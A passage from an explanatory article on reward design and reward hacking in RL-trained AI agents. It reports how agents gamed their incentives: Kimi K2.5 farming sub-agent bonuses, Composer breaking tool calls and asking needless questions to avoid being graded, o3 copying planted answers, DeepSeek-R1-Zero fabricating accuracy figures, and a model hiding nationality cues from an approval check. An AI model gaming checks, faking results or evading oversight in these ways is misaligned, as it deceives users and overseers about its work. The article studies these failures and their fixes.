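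An agent can farm this bonus by launching many sub-agents without usefully dividing the task. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism". To prevent it, the company added the middle term, which is based on the share of sub-agents that finish their assigned jobs. It also lowers both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.02 for launching a sub-agent, 0.2 if all its sub-agents finish, and 1 for a right answer. These amounts and the strategies and success rates in the table are invented.

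| Strategy | Average reward with bonuses | Average reward without bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 useful sub-agents, 4 finish, right 60% of the time | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| 40 sub-agents with impossible jobs, right 30% of the time | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 40 sub-agents with trivial jobs, right 30% of the time | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The finish term penalizes impossible jobs but not trivial ones, because a sub-agent that only has to report today's date will always finish. It can even favour trivial jobs over useful ones that sometimes fail. In this example, only removing the bonuses makes the useful strategy the best one. The schedule makes sense if an activity bonus helps while an agent does too little and harms once it does enough, as the retry bonus results suggested.

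Moonshot also limits the length of an attempt in a way that favours working in parallel. It doesn't count every step that every agent takes. For each stage of the task, it counts the orchestrator's own steps, *m*, plus those of the slowest sub-agent, *s*:

$$\text{critical steps} = (m_1 + s_1) + (m_2 + s_2) + \dots$$

If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents, and they take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps because only the longest sub-agent run is included. Dividing the same 52 steps into jobs of 17, 17 and 18 lowers the count to 19, so the orchestrator gains by dividing work evenly. Adding twenty idle sub-agents that take two steps each doesn't change the count. If an orchestrator learned early in training to launch too many sub-agents, it would therefore have little incentive to stop, as long as the extra ones didn't spoil the answer.

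Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. The finished model scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with sub-agents and 60.6% alone. Clearing old material from its context raised the single agent's score to 74.9%, which closed most of the gap. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many separate facts, the model scored 79.0% with sub-agents and 72.7% without them, and it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster with them. These comparisons don't measure what the bonus contributed, because that would take a second training run without it.

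The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists launching idle sub-agents among five recurring kinds of reward hacking, and says Moonshot's finish term and critical steps mitigate this behaviour. But the evidence for Kimi K2.5 is Moonshot's own description, which doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred before or after the safeguards.

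Outsiders can at least test Kimi K2.5. In *SwarmBench* (2026), it had more sub-agents running at once, on average, than any other model tested. Yet it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Some of Kimi K2.5's sub-agents may have been unnecessary, or it may have divided the work unevenly, so that one slow sub-agent delayed the whole task.

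Unnecessary sub-agents can be expensive. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that on randomly chosen coding tasks, parallel sub-agents raised the cost severalfold but improved the final score only slightly. An orchestrator can also be trained without a bonus. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains one for research tasks by rewarding only the final outcome, and measures the time saved without rewarding it.

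### How Composer avoided being graded

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the reverse of farming. Cursor trained Composer, the AI agent built into its code editor, on users' reactions, and Composer learned to avoid work that might earn a negative reward.

Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, records how they respond to its work, and converts the responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests the new version, and releases it if the scores haven't dropped much. The cycle takes about five hours. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so the reward reflects what they did with real code.

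Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

Suppose, again with invented amounts, that a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. An attempt with a chance *p* of success then earns 2*p* − 1 on average.

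| Chance of success | Genuine attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

While Cursor discarded examples with broken calls, a broken call was a better option than a genuine attempt whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Training on failed attempts makes genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely, even though the model doesn't train on the discarded examples.

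Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the table, a genuine attempt with any chance of success then earns more than a broken call.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but they give no figures for how often this happened or how strongly it depended on task difficulty. Training could produce the pattern without anything like a plan, simply by penalizing genuine attempts at hard tasks and not penalizing broken calls.

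Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. With the amounts above, it would do better to ask whenever the user was more likely to reject an edit than keep it. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply.

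Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward until the editing rate was stable, but it doesn't say how. One option would be a fixed penalty for each question, though its size would matter. A penalty of 0.2 would make editing better than asking above a 40% chance of success instead of 50%, while a penalty of 1 would make asking no better than a certain failure, even when the request was unclear.

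In the experiments with effort penalties, agents stopped using tools because each call reduced their reward. Composer had a different reason to do less. Its reward penalized bad work, and it could avoid the penalty by producing nothing that Cursor would grade. An agent rewarded for results can therefore also learn to do too little, if it can choose which of its attempts count.

OpenAI tracks a similar behavior it calls "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. It became less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The similarity suggests that the problem isn't limited to Cursor, though Williams and colleagues don't link the behavior to a particular reward.

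### Do real users expose the problem?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a problem.

The clarifying questions only partly support this. The reward came from users' reactions, and Composer still learned to exploit it. Cursor discovered the problem because it also tracked how often the model edited code, which the reward didn't include. A user who gets one unnecessary question may just answer it, so the pattern is visible only in counts taken across many conversations.

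Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. Training on real use increased Cursor's measure of how often edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. This is better evidence than most companies provide, but it shows the effect of the training as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the faulty rewards. If the measure is the share of edits that survive, it has the same flaw as the reward, because a model that avoids risky edits would score higher.

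Cursor had already fixed both of the problems it disclosed. Companies have less reason to publish problems they can't fix, and they can't publish ones they haven't noticed. Their reports are credible accounts of what happened, because a company gains little by inventing a flaw, but they are a poor guide to how common such problems are. If few companies report farming, the reason may be that few agents do it or that few companies check for it.

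### What a long attempt costs

For its next model, Composer 2, Cursor also charged for effort. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it wanted quick answers to easy requests and longer work on hard ones. The charge therefore rises with effort, but each further unit costs less than the one before:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1 - q)}$$

Here *x* is a weighted combination of the number of tool calls, the number of turns, and the number of tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final message. *k* and *q* control how quickly the penalty flattens out as *x* grows. With *q* = 0, each unit of *x* adds the same penalty.

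The table compares an ordinary charge with a flattening one (*k* = 1, *q* = 0.5). Both depend only on the number of calls and are scaled to equal 0.1 for three calls.

| Calls | Same charge for each call | Flattening charge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 99 | 3.30 | 0.90 |

In the invented search task, a question that needed twelve searches to raise the chance of a right answer by 0.4 broke even at a charge of 0.033 per search. With the flattening charge, the total charge for the same searches was 0.26, so they were clearly worthwhile.

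However, the formula lowers the penalty per call in any long attempt, even when an agent is merely lost on an easy task. After 24 calls, ten more useless ones reduce the reward by about 0.09, compared with 0.33 under the ordinary penalty. The penalty for the first call is also slightly higher, at 0.041 instead of 0.033, which could discourage a quick check on a task that looks easy. Cursor describes the penalty as simply added to the reward and doesn't say that it depends on success, so the shortest failed attempt may score highest among the failures.

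Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards, because in GRPO that division magnifies small penalties. Moonshot's training method for Kimi K2.5 also leaves it out.

Cursor's penalty also counts the text that tools return, so an agent gains less by packing more queries into each call than it could under SlimSearcher. Cursor reports that with this penalty, the model learned efficient habits such as making several tool calls in parallel, which saves turns without hiding any work.

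Other habits needed separate corrections. Cursor penalizes the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Writing a list is an easy way to look organised, although the model could also avoid this penalty by not making one. During training, the model also began to put long stretches of reasoning into code comments, and at times used no tool but the terminal. Cursor says it occasionally added rewards when it saw such behaviour. The model may have moved reasoning into comments because tokens there were penalized less than tokens in its private reasoning, but the report doesn't identify a cause.

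Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor had also trained Composer 2 further on code before reinforcement learning began, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty used during reinforcement learning.

Moonshot tested a different method, which it calls Toggle, on the earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking. Toggle sets a token budget for each problem from the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training, then leaves it unchanged. Training alternates between phases with and without the budget. In a budget phase, an answer *y* to problem *x* earns

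$$\tilde r(x, y) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if average accuracy on } x < \lambda \text{ or } |y| \le \text{budget}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where |*y*| is the answer's length and λ is an accuracy threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the budget is 10,000 tokens. If the model solves the problem in seven of eight attempts, a right answer of 12,000 tokens earns nothing in a budget phase. If it solves the problem in only two, the same answer earns full reward. Since the budget never moves, one lucky short answer late in training can't tighten it, as it could under OTC-PO.

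*Kimi K2.5* reports that Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Unlike the claims about sub-agents, this result comes from comparing the same model before and after Toggle. Moonshot added the phases without a budget because models it had trained under rigid budgets couldn't use extra tokens well on hard problems, and cut their reasoning short even when they had room to continue.

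## Tests of finished models, and the case for judging the steps

Composer avoided bad grades by producing work that Cursor didn't grade. An agent can also earn a good grade for work it never did, if there is an easier way to pass the check. An outcome reward then reinforces the shortcut as strongly as it would reinforce doing the work.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often finished models take such shortcuts. The test covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of technical work: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each kind has six steps. The agent can run commands and Python code, and its instructions don't mention monitoring or cheating.

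Every task can be solved honestly, but there is often a shortcut. In one log task, the working folder contains a file of precomputed answers that the instructions don't mention. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found the file and copied the answers in two. In a pipeline task, the agent has to train a model and report its accuracy, but the submission script only checks that the numbers are there. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file. Skipping or faking required work like this accounted for 31% of shortcuts, more than any other type.

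An effort penalty would make the log shortcut more attractive. With a penalty of 0.02 per call, the honest attempt earns 0.84 and the attempt with the copied answer earns 0.96. Penalizing only right answers doesn't help, because the copied answers are right. SlimSearcher's formula, which compares each right answer with the one that used the fewest calls, would leave the honest attempt only 9% of its reward.

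The table shows how often nine of the models took at least one shortcut, on the standard tasks and on harder versions.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
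| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions have the same shortcuts but need more honest work. Successful honest attempts took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the easier versions. All 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder versions. Thaman concludes that shortcuts appear when they are simpler than the honest solution. But the harder tasks also have tighter time and memory limits, so some agents may have tried the honest solution first and cheated only when it failed.

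Thaman also linked steps into chains, where each step needs the results of earlier ones. Agents rarely took shortcuts in chains of one or two steps. The rate rose moderately up to four steps, then sharply at five, where it averaged 8.1%. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first graded on hidden data, so the agent can't check its own work. Longer chains also offer more opportunities to cheat. If an agent had a 2% chance of cheating at each step, it would cheat in 4% of two-step chains and almost 10% of five-step chains. The sample is also small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five chains out of 65.

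Thaman then closed some of the loopholes by removing stray files, varying the intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and putting the grader out of the agent's reach. These changes cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The agents had fewer shortcuts to take, so the drop doesn't mean they became more honest. But the same changes would be useful during training, since an outcome reward can reinforce only shortcuts that work.

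Some of the smaller figures are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. Thaman describes ten instances of each kind of task and 35 chains per model, which is too few to produce a nonzero rate as low as the 0.4% reported for DeepSeek-V3 on pipeline tasks. The 6.5% average is also higher than the average of the 13 standard rates, which is 4.6%. Such problems affect the large differences between models less than the small ones.

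### What a finished model reveals about its training

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of attempts and V3 in 0.6%. The gap was similar on all four kinds of task.

This comparison is the closest the benchmark comes to comparing rewards, but the two models' training differed in everything after the initial stage. R1-Zero may take shortcuts because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because it never saw the examples that taught V3 how to carry out a request properly. Models from the other companies show the same pattern, with o3 taking shortcuts far more often than GPT-4o. But the two Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, and they took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

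Like any test of finished models, the benchmark can't show which reward produced the behaviour. The models' stated reasons don't show this either. When a model's reasoning was visible, 72% of the attempts with shortcuts included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient.

The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven newer agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Both tests found reward hacking in agents that had an honest way to do the task, though at very different rates.

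### Judging a step before its result is known

If agents can game the check on the final result, a developer could judge how they work instead. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for this in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). The organisation worked on AI for literature reviews, where readers trust a conclusion because the reviewer searched widely and discarded weak studies. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they hadn't watched many similar telescopes succeed.

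A developer using this approach to build a system that answers questions from the web would train separate models to write queries, extract relevant passages and summarise them. Each model would learn from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task. The opposite approach is to train the whole system on whether its final answers are right, as developers did with many of the search agents described so far.

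Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer judging the process. First, the outcome of some tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades, arrives too late to train on. Second, a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find ways to score well that its designers neither intended nor understand, such as tampering with whatever measures the outcome.

They also concede that training on outcomes has usually worked better. Adjusting the whole system to raise a single measure almost always improves the score on that measure, and in image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. The mixed record of step rewards for search agents fits this, since rewarding steps with several of Xu and colleagues' graders worked worse than rewarding the answer alone.

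### Looking only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step *t* with the reward for that step and all later ones:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

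$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

The approval $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee. Training gives the agent no incentive to set up a trick that would earn reward later, because it doesn't credit earlier steps with later rewards.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of these tests that it passed.

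In an invented example, a thorough set of tests and a trivial one both score 0.9 for correctness. The agent's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training gives the thorough tests a reward of 1.5 and the trivial ones 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA gives both a reward of 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. Those with ordinary training learned to write correct but overly simple tests, and their programs scored well on those tests but poorly on a hidden set of good ones. The MONA agents got lower scores during training but did better on the hidden tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had to prompt the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

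In the invented example, MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests but doesn't reward thorough ones either. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

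### Would approval stop farming?

A short horizon alone wouldn't stop farming. If each search earns an immediate bonus of 0.1, the agent doesn't need to plan ahead to collect it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. Farming would stop if an overseer saw that the agent was rephrasing the same query for the fourth time and withheld approval.

The short horizon does help if the overseer is slightly too generous. Suppose the overseer gives every search, even an empty one, an approval of 0.2, and an agent has a 70% chance of answering correctly. Under ordinary training, 27 more empty searches would add 5.4 to its reward. A MONA agent compares 0.2 for another search with 0.7 for answering now, so it answers. But if its chance of being right is only 10%, it compares 0.2 with 0.1 at every step, so it keeps searching until it reaches the limit.

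Approval that is too low causes the opposite problem. In the invented task where three searches raise the chance of a right answer from 30% to 70%, an overseer might credit each search with a third of the improvement, or 0.13. Answering from memory earns 0.3 at once, so the agent never searches. The overseer would have to set the approval for a useful search above 0.3, for example at 0.7, the chance of success it leads to.

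The agent can also mislead the overseer, because MONA leaves it with an incentive to make a step look useful. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its actions before approval could make this kind of reward hacking more likely. For example, a search agent might learn to attach a convincing reason to every pointless query.

Basing approval on real results doesn't solve this. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, which predicted the right decision. When the researchers approved summaries according to the decisions a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent learned to signal nationality through their tone. Gao and colleagues labelled steps in mathematics similarly, by having a model finish the solution from each step. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that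 depends on what happens after a step.

The overseer therefore has to predict which steps are useful. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well language models do this. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts by tool-using agents as helpful, neutral or harmful, and two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. The best of 20 models matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or that there was none, in 65.8% of attempts.

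The models tended to be too generous, often labelling neutral steps as helpful. Neutral steps include redundant restatements, the kind of step an agent would use to farm rewards.

Fan and colleagues also used the step labels to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA question. For all five models they tried, choosing the attempt with the most helpful steps gave worse results than choosing the one with the highest share of helpful steps, even though none of the agents had trained on the labels. The differences were 3.8 to 7.6 percentage points, or two to four questions if the test had 53, as the percentages suggest. The labels did contain useful information, because filtering attempts by predicted success and then using the labels gave better results than using predicted success alone.

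A narrower option is to penalize specific bad actions that a program can detect. Agents trained this way in *RLVP* (2026) took about a sixth as many destructive actions as agents trained only on outcomes, and issued more productive commands. An agent can't gain reward by repeating a penalized action, but *RLVP* also recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct action, so the designer has to prevent the agent from collecting that credit repeatedly.

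### Do effort penalties discourage checking?

An agent that checks its work uses extra calls or tokens, often without changing the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the agent is right 90% of the time, and a check catches and fixes half of its mistakes. The check raises accuracy to 95%, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for the extra effort is less than 0.05. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the same check raises accuracy to 80% and is worthwhile for any penalty below 0.2. An effort penalty should therefore eliminate checks first on questions that the agent usually gets right.

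In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in written reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, with and without a reward for short solutions. They calculated the average number of tokens between words that suggest reflection, such as "wait" and "check". A higher number means less frequent reflection.

| Problems, from easy to hard | Tokens between such words, no length reward | With length reward | Accuracy, no length reward | With length reward |
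|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98 | 814 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MATH500 | 108 | 128 | 93.4% | 88.4% |
| Gaokao23 | 89 | 115 | 82.3% | 72.2% |
| AMC23 | 98 | 120 | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| AIME24 | 82 | 99 | 50.4% | 50.0% |

On the easiest problems, the model went from using about 16 of these words per solution to about one in every two solutions. On the hardest problems, the spacing between these words changed little, but the solutions were shorter, so the number per solution still fell by about a third.

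Reduced reflection doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. On Gaokao23, a set of Chinese exam questions, accuracy fell by ten points although the spacing changed only modestly. The length reward also gave short wrong answers up to 0.5, which may have encouraged the model to give up careful work. When Deng and colleagues rewarded brevity only in right answers and penalized solutions with very few reflective words, accuracy on GSM8K recovered to 92.7%, with solutions still about a third shorter than the original model's. A model could avoid that penalty by writing "wait" without checking anything, but the recovery in accuracy suggests this model did more than that.

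Other length rewards seem to do less harm. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its models backtracked less but devoted a stable share of their reasoning to verification. When the target length depended on the question's difficulty, a small model used 63% fewer tokens on AIME24 and its accuracy rose by 6.1 points.

Models can lose some checking without harm. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections don't change a model's answer, although training on examples with more reflection raised accuracy. Outcome rewards can also produce too much checking. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), words associated with checking became more common during training, even after the model had reached the right answer. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes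 excess reflection and reports equal or better accuracy with fewer tokens.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for language models that use tools. The small code-repair controller comes closest. When the students penalized it for using tokens and running tests, it ran slightly fewer tests per attempt, but this is weak evidence because the unpenalized controller used for comparison had barely learned anything. The question matters more for agents with tools, because an agent that skips a check before sending an email or deleting a file may not be able to undo the mistake.

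Some developers penalize too little effort directly. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deducting 0.1 when an agent stops before making a minimum number of tool calls. An agent could avoid the deduction by making empty calls, but it gains nothing from making more than the minimum.
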